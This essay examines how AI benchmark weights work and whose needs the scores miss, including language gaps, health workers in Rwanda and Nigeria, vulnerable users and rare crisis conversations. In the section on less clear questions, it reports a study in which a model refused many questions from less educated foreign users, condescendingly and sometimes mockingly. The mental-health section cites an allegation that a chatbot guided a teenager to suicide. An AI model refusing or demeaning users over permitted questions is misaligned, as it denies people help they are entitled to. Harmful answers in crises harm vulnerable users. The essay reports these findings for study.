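Leaving out a test on which all models do equally well has little effect on their ranking. It matters more for measuring how much the models differ in practice. Suppose two models both answer 95% of everyday questions correctly, but one solves 60% of hard problems and the other 40%. An index that counts only the hard problems puts them 20 points apart. For a person who asks everyday questions nine times out of ten and poses hard problems the rest of the time, the scores are 91.5% and 89.5%, a difference of 2 points.

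Hudson's rule also lets AI companies influence the weights, since they decide which results to publish. A test of compliance with banking rules may be highly relevant to a bank, but it gets a low weight if few developers report a score on it, a limitation Hudson acknowledges. Some benchmarks count more than once, because Hudson sorts them by the kind of work they test and can list the same benchmark under several kinds. MMLU, for instance, is listed under three.

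### GDPval and the wage bill

OpenAI used economic value to choose the occupations in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they took the five computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as computer-based if one of OpenAI's models classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

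Total wages are average pay multiplied by the number of workers, so an occupation of 100,000 people who earn $150,000 each has the same total as one of 375,000 people who earn $40,000 each. Weighting by total wages follows the "one dollar, one vote" rule of a spending-weighted price index, with employers' spending on labour in place of households' spending on goods. A well-paid worker therefore counts for more than a badly paid one, and unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, doesn't count.

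The resemblance ends once an occupation is on the list. Every occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and 5 in the public one, so each makes up 1/44 of the benchmark, or 2.3%. Wages determine whether an occupation is included but don't affect its weight. An occupation that just misses the top five in its sector gets a weight of zero.

GDPval also leaves out manual work, tasks involving communication between people, and tasks that require personal data or a company's own software. Its designers call it a limited first version. Within the occupations it includes, it is far broader than most benchmarks, and each task is based on work that a professional produced.

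*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how much economic value AI models produce per unit of energy, gives GDPval's occupations unequal weights. Each occupation's weight combines its sector's share of gross domestic product with the occupation's share of jobs in that sector. The weights exclude wages to avoid counting them twice, because each task's value is already the time an expert needed multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. A model that matches the expert on a two-hour task is credited with $40 if that wage is $20 and $160 if it is $80.

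Weighting by dollars changes which work AI appears to do best. Zeinali and colleagues tested GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, and found that it matched or beat experts most often in personal care and service work, such as preparing travel itineraries, but produced the most net value per task in architecture and engineering, where a success is worth more money.

### Ten tasks out of 498

Sometimes the formula sets weights that nobody chose. SWE-fficiency, another benchmark for speeding up software, has 498 tasks and gives partial credit. An agent's score on a task is its speedup divided by the speedup that a human expert achieved, so an agent that does as well as the expert gets 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the task scores *s*:

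score = 498 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₄₉₈)

Any task score below 0.001 counts as 0.001. A task on which the agent equals the expert adds 1 to the denominator of the overall score, and a task with the minimum score adds 1,000. If an agent equalled the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum on the last one, that one task would make up two-thirds of the denominator, and the overall score would be 498/1,497, or 0.33, instead of 1.

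Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated these shares for eight public submissions that used the same agent software with different models. Each submission's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator, compared with 2% for any ten tasks under equal weights. In the submission that used Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up 33.6%. Because each submission's failures determine its weights, two submissions to the same benchmark can in effect be scored on different task mixes.

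One argument for the harmonic mean is that if every program took one minute after the expert's changes, the score would compare the expert's total running time with the agent's, and one extremely slow program really would dominate the agent's total.

The treatment of failures is harder to defend, because the penalty depends on how much the expert happened to speed up the program. If an agent's changes don't work, the program is scored as though the agent had changed nothing. When the expert made the program 500 times faster, the agent's score is then 1/500 and the failure adds 500 to the denominator, compared with 2 when the expert only doubled the speed.

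Chen and colleagues tried raising the minimum task score from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, though their results on individual tasks had not changed. They do not claim that 0.5 is the right minimum, and they think a heavy penalty for severe slowdowns can be reasonable. But they are concerned that a reader of the ranking cannot tell whether a submission ranked higher because it did better in general or because it avoided a few severe slowdowns.

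The choice of formula also explains part of the disagreement between SWE-fficiency and GSO. The GPT-5 submission came second of eight on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to both benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.76. When they applied the harmonic mean to both, the correlation fell to 0.24.

### Programming and the rest of the job market

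A narrow benchmark may cause little trouble if others fill the gaps. To check whether they do, Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, against the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to fields of work and general skills. In a manual check of 90 tasks, its matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

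The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field that, by their calculation, has 7.6% of US jobs. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, puts the same field at 4%. One possible reason for the gap is that O\*NET divides some official occupations into several specialised ones, so adding these up can count the same workers more than once. On either figure, programming makes up a far larger share of the benchmarks than of the job market.

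Wang and colleagues blame the lack of other tasks on "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where they can state a task clearly and check the answer easily. It isn't simply that other jobs are physical. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of legal work and of architecture and engineering, but these fields received 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the matches respectively. Economic value doesn't explain the pattern either, since management also accounts for a large share of total pay.

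Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers. These skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, respectively, when Wang and colleagues weight each occupation by how important the skill is to it. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, though most jobs do.

These totals depend on how many tasks Wang and colleagues took from each benchmark. WorkArena, a benchmark of routine office tasks, has 16,833 tasks, but they sampled only 300 because many were alike. They used all 220 public tasks from GDPval, so it counts about three-quarters as much as WorkArena, which has 77 times as many tasks. This sampling is probably sensible, but a different rule would give different percentages, and the number of tasks doesn't measure how seriously developers take each benchmark.

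Wang and colleagues also concede that programming is useful in many fields, since software can do part of the work in almost all of them. An agent that gets better at coding may therefore become more helpful to an accountant. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because general programming tests leave out much of what is specific to accounting or law.

### What people ask AI to do

Employment is an imperfect guide for benchmarks, because people also use AI outside work and many jobs include little that a chatbot can do. Miller and Tang started from how people use AI instead. They took tasks from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, chose those in which ChatGPT could save the most time, and sorted them into six capabilities. They then applied the same six capabilities to records of over four million prompts to Claude. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half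 of all prompts, and Miller and Tang linked each of these tasks to at least one capability.

| Capability | Example | Share of use | Widely used benchmark in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Writing code | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | Checking an email for tone | 58.9% | None found |
| Generation | Drafting a page for a bakery's website | 25.5% | Few |
| Information retrieval | Looking up the price of mangoes | 16.6% | Yes |
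| Summarisation | Condensing an author's argument | 16.6% | Few |
| Data structuring | Reformatting a list of references | 4.0% | None found |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many tasks involve more than one capability. For example, Miller and Tang count correcting errors in software as both technical assistance and reviewing work. The gap for reviewing work is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table, since coding benchmarks test whether a model can fix faulty software, though not whether it can give useful comments on an essay.

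Claude's users are also unusual, and newer data show different mixes of use for Claude and ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that the leading uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. Multimedia, including making or analysing images, accounted for 7.8% of messages and was growing fastest. At work, people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task as they were outside work.

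An earlier OpenAI study used data up to mid-2025. In it, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of use and seeking information for 24%, according to a summary by United Nations University. OpenAI reported that these two uses and writing made up three-quarters of conversations, and described coding as a niche activity.

Both sets of ChatGPT figures describe consumer use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which tracks message topics up to September 2026, also excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understate business and technical use.

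Anthropic's June 2026 report sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures leave out Claude Code, the company's separate programming tool. Personal conversations made up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

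Estimates of how much people use Claude for coding depend on the definition of coding. The Decoder, a news site, citing Anthropic's previous study, reports that coding was the top use in February 2026, at 35%. The figures of a sixth and 35% don't necessarily conflict, because a conversation about programming can end in an explanation instead of code.

The weights also depend on the unit used to count usage. If each message counts once, someone who sends a hundred messages a day has a hundred times the influence of someone who sends one, much as a rich household has more influence on a spending-weighted price index. Usage can instead be weighted by computation, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work-related conversations, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical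 explanation uses about a fifth as many. Weighted by tokens, one app-building conversation would therefore count as much as about 15 explanations.

The Intelligence Index gives coding a 25% weight, which is well above coding's share of consumer ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and between the two estimates for Claude. Science also gets 25%, mostly for research-level work. None of the nine tests is designed to measure personal advice, although practical guidance is one of ChatGPT's leading uses. Usage also differs between groups of people, so even a task mix that matched the mix across all messages would suit some users better than others.

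### Tests that were never meant to represent use

Many benchmark designers could reply that they want to find the limits of what models can do, not represent the tasks people use them for. On this view, it makes sense to fill Humanity's Last Exam with questions that models had failed, or to include only the hard subset of CritPt in an index, because questions that every model answers correctly don't help locate those limits.

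This defence works well for an individual test with a stated purpose. It is less convincing for composite indexes, whose publishers offer them as a guide to choosing a model. Artificial Analysis cautions that its index may not apply directly to every use, but also says its methodology emphasises "real-world applicability". Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate versions for fields such as law and healthcare, which would be unnecessary if one set of weights suited everyone. OpenAI likewise presents GDPval as a broad sample of the work in the 44 occupations it covers.

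A model's limits in one kind of work may also be a poor guide to its ability in another. Mistral Large 4 scores three times as high on knowledge work as on science, so a buyer who judged its office skills by its science score would badly underestimate them.

Reddy and Pogge similarly accepted PPPs based on a broad basket for comparing economies but not for counting the poor. A test of extremely hard programming problems is also reasonable, but using its score to choose a model for a school or a clinic is not.

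## Whose benefits and harms do AI benchmark scores miss?

Benchmark scores tend to overstate how well AI models serve people who write in a less common language, phrase their questions badly or can only run a small model. The gap can be barely measurable, or large enough that someone gets a dangerous answer instead of a correct one. It seldom changes which model ranks first. Harms are harder to find in a score than lost benefits, because the worst harms are so rare that they hardly affect an average.

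### Use, stakes and exposure

A man who asks a chatbot once whether his chest pain can wait until Monday has far more at stake than a programmer who sends one a hundred messages a day. People can also be exposed to a model's mistakes without using it, as when a health worker consults a chatbot about a patient or an employer uses a model to read job applicants' CVs.

Usage records, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic publish, describe the programmer well, but the man with chest pain counts for only one message. The patient and the applicant send no messages, so they get no weight. Reweighting the existing items alone would not help them much, because their interests can differ from the user's. If a benchmark tests whether an employer gets a usable shortlist, a model could score 100% while rejecting good applicants. The benchmark would need a new item that checks who was rejected.

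A benchmark can at least account for stakes by weighting each kind of message by how often it occurs multiplied by how much damage a bad answer does. Suppose one message in 2,000 comes from someone in a crisis. Model A answers 98% of ordinary messages well but only 60% of crisis messages, while model B manages 96% and 95%. Weighted by use alone, A scores 98.0 and B scores 96.0. If a bad answer in a crisis does 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, crisis messages get 83% of the weight, and B scores 95 to A's 66. The factor of 10,000 is invented, and choosing a real one would be as much a moral judgement as a measurement.

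### Seven agents outside English

The most direct way to look for lost benefits is to give the same models the same tasks on behalf of different groups. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) did this for languages in *OmnilingualGAIA2*. They started from GAIA2, a benchmark in which an agent handles emails, calendar entries and similar chores on a simulated phone. They used a language model to translate the tasks and the phone's contents into Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, then tested seven agents.

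| Model behind the agent | Tasks solved in English | Average of ten other languages | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse outside English, but their ranking barely changed. The top three stayed the same, and Gemini moved up one place. A Turkish speaker who chose an agent by its English score would therefore choose well but overestimate how well it performs in Turkish.

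These figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which raises the scores of agents that work only some of the time. Claude's gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt, which is what someone faces if they ask once and rely on the result. It was 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed.

Part of that gap comes from the translation. One task concerned events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese translations turned "titles" into job titles, and Claude failed all three attempts in each of these languages, though it had succeeded every time in English. A Spanish speaker who wrote the request herself would not have made that mistake. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of Claude's gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to a marking system that rejected good work. The agent's share would be roughly 8 points on a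 single attempt.

All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online, so the results are weak evidence about a language such as Hausa or Yoruba. Among the ten, the losses were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

### Is the language gap closing?

The answer depends partly on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Caciolai and colleagues also tested four sizes of an older model, Qwen 3.5, and found that the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. Their averages imply that the smallest solved about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in the other languages, while the largest solved about 32% and 19%. The average score in the other languages therefore rose from about 55% to 60% of the English score.

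Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, argue that researchers should measure this carry-over directly. They asked 20 models each question ten times in each language and estimated how much of its success rate in the original language a model keeps when the questions are translated. A score of 1 means it keeps all of it. On school mathematics in ten languages other than English, the median score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for a group of newer ones. On multiple-choice questions in 28 languages, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers consider both tests nearly solved, though they warn that some newer models may have seen the questions during training.

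They found no such progress on a third test, which asks about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. They consider this less important in practice because a model can search the web, but that doesn't help people whose model runs offline.

Translation into low-resource languages, those with little text to train on, is improving. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average scores for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the earliest and latest models it covers. Scores for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap shrank by about a third. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

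The remaining gap depends heavily on the model. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), fell from 79.0 to 27.8. The pattern is similar in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia. On one of its tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped only from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in low-resource languages, while open-weight models dropped much further. On summarising articles, Gemini's scores were almost the same in every language group.

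An average over many languages can also hide large differences between them. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers older models, including Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, and finds that they did better on average in English than in African languages. But Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating into African languages was much harder.

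### Western questions in 42 languages

Translating a benchmark changes its language but not its subject matter. MMLU, for example, includes questions on American law, accounting and history. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators check 2,850 of its questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels and African cultures for 1.1%. A Swahili translation of such a test therefore partly measures a model's knowledge of the United States.

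The same researchers ranked 14 models separately on the questions that needed cultural knowledge and on those that did not, and compared each ranking with the one for the full sample. On the cultural questions, the models moved by a combined average of 7.3 places per language, or only about half a place per model, compared with a combined 3.7 places on the others. Part of this difference arises because the other questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one.

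These were 2024 models, and the finding is narrow. The cultural questions are mostly Western, so they cover too little of what people in Kenya need to know to show how models would rank on it.

### A health worker's alternatives

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller benefit, because the benefit depends on what other help the person could have got. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who provide basic care with limited training. Local doctors and nurses and five AI models answered the questions. Experts marked a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions and understanding of local conditions.

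The models scored 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English. But Gemini 2 Flash had outscored local doctors by an average of 0.83 points, and the four models that gave usable answers in Kinyarwanda still did better than the clinicians. A benchmark that reported only the language gap would have left out the comparison with clinicians.

The advantage over clinicians may be exaggerated. Clinicians wrote short answers, and the evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, well-organised ones. Nurses had also rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions before the test, partly because some lacked the information needed for a sound reply. A busy health worker may well ask questions like those. The Kinyarwanda comparison used 105 different questions from the English one, so part of the 0.15 difference could be due to the questions. The study did not follow any of the patients such answers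 would affect.

Accuracy scores also leave out what an answer costs. The Kinyarwanda replies used about 30% more tokens than the English ones, which raised the price per reply from $0.0035 to $0.0044. That hardly matters beside the $3.80 that a nurse's answer cost, but the gap between languages can be much larger. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens different systems need for the same text. With OpenAI's o200k system, Swahili takes 1.5 times as many as English and Amharic 7.4 times as many. The Amharic figure is only 2.5 with Gemma 4, and it fell from 9.7 with Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.1 with Llama 4. This resembles the shop-price problem in the ICP, where two people buy the same item but one pays more.

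### When only a small model will run

The Rwandan results came from models that run in large data centres, but a clinic with an unreliable internet connection may have to use one that fits on its own computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models and one leading model, Google's Gemini, on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, written in matching English and Hausa versions. Two Hausa speakers marked the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful.

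The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Gemini's average fell from 2.00 to 1.75, and the markers considered none of its answers harmful. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The guidelines require six months of treatment, and stopping early can lead to drug-resistant disease.

The markers flagged 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers as harmful. The Hausa figure drops to 25% if an unintelligible reply counts as harmful only when the question describes an emergency. Some failures were obvious. One medical model mostly ran out of time, and Llama 3.1 sometimes replied in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Fluent wrong answers are more dangerous because a person who needs the advice is unlikely to spot the mistake.

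With only 128 answers, the exact averages are uncertain. The second marker gave the small models an average of 0.18 in Hausa instead of just below zero. Several of those models were also old, so newer ones may do better. But the difference between the small models and Gemini is too large for the marking to explain. A published score for a leading model in English reflects neither the language nor the model that the Hausa clinic uses. In this test, changing only one of these lowered the score by a limited amount, while changing both removed almost all of it.

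Comparisons like these require the same marking in every language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) gives scores in six languages for 30 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, but GPT-5.5 marked the English answers and human experts marked the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher in Swahili (0.68) than in English (0.44), and the different markers may account for the entire gap.

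### People who ask less clearly

Two people who ask the same question in the same language can get different answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of an invented user before each multiple-choice question. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending, and some mocked the way they spoke.

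Those models are now outdated, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the question instead. They wrote versions of 60 low-risk health questions with and without medical vocabulary and clear structure, in English and Chinese. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered all of them, so the refusals seem to have disappeared, at least for this kind of question. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

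All five models still left out slightly more useful information when the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, by an average of 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference between the most and least informative models was 0.79 points, more than six times as large. For a person with little medical knowledge, choosing a more informative model would therefore help far more than learning to phrase questions like a doctor. Overall, questions in Chinese got slightly more complete answers than those in English.

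In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a larger effect of imperfect English. They took real requests in Chinese and had a model translate each into English at different levels of skill, so one version might have good spelling but a muddled structure. Then 34 open-weight models answered 5,000 of these prompts, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

Moving up one level on a four-level scale of English skill improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect of writing. A model ten times as large gained about 0.21 points. Someone three levels lower on the most influential aspect would lose about 0.42 points, as much as from using a model a hundred times smaller. The models' answers reflected weak organisation and limited vocabulary in the user's writing, but not spelling and grammar mistakes.

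Some of this would happen with a human helper too. One of the two most influential aspects was content, meaning how fully the request develops its topic, and a vague request is hard for anyone to answer well. The grades were also rough, correlating at only 0.55 with human ratings. Zhou and colleagues graded only the first reply, which a user can often correct by asking again. They point out that asking again takes extra time and effort, which is itself a burden.

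Older results suggest that better models do not automatically remove the problem. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests models with questions written in the style of many invented people. Fourteen of these people were consistently among the worst served, regardless of the models' size or age. Nine of the 14 had not finished high school and four were elderly. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects, but the studies it cites date from 2021 to 2025, so they do not show how large the effect is in today's models.

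### The same answer for different people

The studies so far compare different answers, but the same answer can also be safe for one person and harmful for another. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless for most people but risky for someone who takes insulin. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) argues that safety benchmarks rely on general standards and overlook such differences.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this matters. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors like debt, isolation and chronic illness. A grading model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one.

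When the grader had no client profile, it scored the answers about 5, which the scale defines as safe. When it had the profile of a highly vulnerable client, it scored the same answers about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. An average over everyone would hide most of this variation. If a third of users scored 6, a third 5 and a third 3, the mean would be 4.7, close to the 5 that the grader gave without a profile.

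Users can only partly solve this by explaining their situation. The researchers added up to five facts about the client to the question, chosen either by professionals as important for safety or by ordinary users as things they would probably mention. The two lists were nearly the same. The models' new answers scored almost 4 for highly vulnerable clients, which closed about half of the gap.

These scores come from a model grader that nobody had checked against human experts. The grader may give any advice a lower score when the profile is full of debts and illnesses, whether or not the advice has become more dangerous. The professionals also wrote the profiles with unsafe advice in mind. A drop in scores is plausible and occurred for all three models in both subjects, but its size, two points, is a weak guide to how much harm people would suffer.

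### Half a message in a thousand

Benchmark scores can also miss severe harms, because the conversations in which they could occur are a tiny part of the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a benchmark drew its prompts at random from real messages, a model could give a terrible answer to every suicidal user and still score 99.95%.

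Such a benchmark would often contain no relevant prompts. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 61% chance of including none with signs of suicidal thoughts and a 90% chance of including none with signs of psychosis or mania. Collecting 100 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts would require sampling about 200,000 messages, and collecting 100 with signs of psychosis or mania would require about a million.

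The number of people involved is still large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed.

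The rates themselves are uncertain. OpenAI explains that when something is very rare, a fairly accurate detector can flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose 100 messages in a million show real signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

OpenAI therefore supplements data from ordinary traffic with tests on difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to produce a bad reply. On more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automatic grader judged that 91% of an updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. If the same improvement applied to all suicidal messages, it would raise a score weighted by use by 0.007 points.

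The drawback of this approach is that the result no longer shows how often harm occurs. OpenAI notes that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer.

### How much should each hazard count?

When a safety test no longer mirrors ordinary use, its designers must decide how many cases of each hazard to include. OpenAI's work covers three kinds of mental-health risk, including emotional reliance, in which a person's attachment to the chatbot harms their other relationships. The share of each hazard depends on what one counts.

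| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages with signs of the three risks | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Share of users with signs of the three risks | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| Share of responses that clinicians reviewed | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| Automatic score, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automatic score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

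The first three rows are OpenAI's figures divided by their totals, and some people and messages count under more than one risk. Psychosis and mania made up over a third of the clinicians' review but only a ninth of the messages. That may be sensible, since a psychotic episode can be very serious and a test needs enough cases to be informative.

The previous GPT-5's average score depends heavily on how the three categories are weighted. It is 51% with equal weights and 62% when weighted by messages, which gives little weight to psychosis and mania, its worst category at 27%. The updated model averages 93% either way because its three scores are nearly the same. OpenAI reports the three scores separately, so readers can see the 27% that either average would have hidden.

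None of these weights reflects how much harm follows from a bad reply. Incident records would reflect this better, but they depend on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to the AI system and making it public. The Australian Psychological Society article mentions one such case, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A few cases like this can reveal a hazard that a benchmark leaves out, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well or how many deaths went unreported.

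The scores also measure agreement with OpenAI's own rules for good replies, rather than what happened to the user afterwards. Clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. On psychosis and mania, they found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, an older model, which was a smaller improvement than the automatic grader found.

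## When does reweighting correct a benchmark score?

Reweighting is the easiest way to correct a score that misrepresents a group, because anyone who has the category scores can do it without writing new questions or running new tests. As with price indexes, new weights change a score only if the group gives extra weight to categories where the model does unusually well or badly. The new score is accurate only if the benchmark contains the tasks the group depends on, the category scores hold for the group's own requests, and the categories that gain weight have enough questions for a precise estimate.

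### Two models and a clinic

Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions on coding, 350 on English writing and 50 that ask for health advice in a language with little text online. Every question counts equally, so the categories have weights of 60%, 35% and 5%. The staff of a rural clinic use AI mainly for health advice in that language. Weights based on their use would be 5% for coding, 35% for English writing and 60% for health advice.

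| | Coding | English writing | Health advice | Score with the benchmark's weights | Score with the clinic's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.858 | 0.583 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.808 | 0.698 |

If the staff picked the leader of the published ranking, they would get A, although B is better for them by more than 11 points.

The clinic's weights move 55 percentage points from coding to health. This lowers A's score by 0.55 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.275 and B's by only 0.55 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.11.

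The ranking of the two models depends only on the difference between their scores on each task and the weight each task gets. A is 0.10 ahead of B on coding, level on writing and 0.20 behind on health, so A leads overall as long as coding has more than twice the weight of health. If writing stays at 35%, B overtakes A once the weight of health exceeds about 22%.

A very different set of weights can also change the scores very little. A team of copywriters might give coding 30%, writing 65% and health 5%. This shifts nearly a third of the total weight, but A's score falls only from 0.858 to 0.843 and B's rises from 0.808 to 0.823.

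### How often do new weights change the winner?

Some benchmarks cover many subjects and rank models almost identically in all of them. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 14 subjects, and *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.95 between the rankings from different subjects. Almost any weighting of those subjects would put the models in nearly the same order. The weighting could still change the models' scores, because a model can beat its rivals in both physics and economics and still score much higher in one than in the other.

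First place depends more on the weights when a leaderboard combines different kinds of test. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered 4,576 models. The model that led with equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws. The equal-weight leader ranked 441st in mathematics, one of the six tests.

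Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. They compared the full ranking with the ranking from each possible set of four benchmarks. On their measure of agreement, where 1 means an identical order, the best set scored 0.943 and the worst 0.764.

Equal weights can also count the same ability twice. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rank models so similarly (a correlation of 0.96) that including both nearly doubles the weight of whatever they measure. Repeated measurements have the same effect. In an example from *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), outside evaluators remeasure thirteen benchmarks, which raises those benchmarks' share of the total from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. A rule that discounts very similar tests limits the rise to about two percentage points.

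Weights matter more to a buyer who is choosing from a shortlist of similar models. Across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, models that did well in mathematics tended to do well on multi-step reasoning puzzles too, with a correlation of about 0.5, largely because bigger models do better on both. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above

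√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

with both. For −0.64 the limit is √0.18, or 0.42. A buyer who needs mathematics and a buyer who needs the puzzles would each do better to look at the separate scores.

### Spreading the weight evenly

If nobody knows a group's weights, one option is to even out the benchmark's mix of questions. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) did this for multiple-choice benchmarks in *The Flaw of Averages*, a study of 19 benchmarks and 36 models. They sorted each benchmark's questions into clusters that a model responded to in similar ways, then removed questions from overrepresented clusters. Scores barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research.

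Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed more questions from the uneven benchmarks, so some of the contrast may come from the heavier cuts. Their results also concern the level of the scores, which can change a lot without changing which model scores highest.

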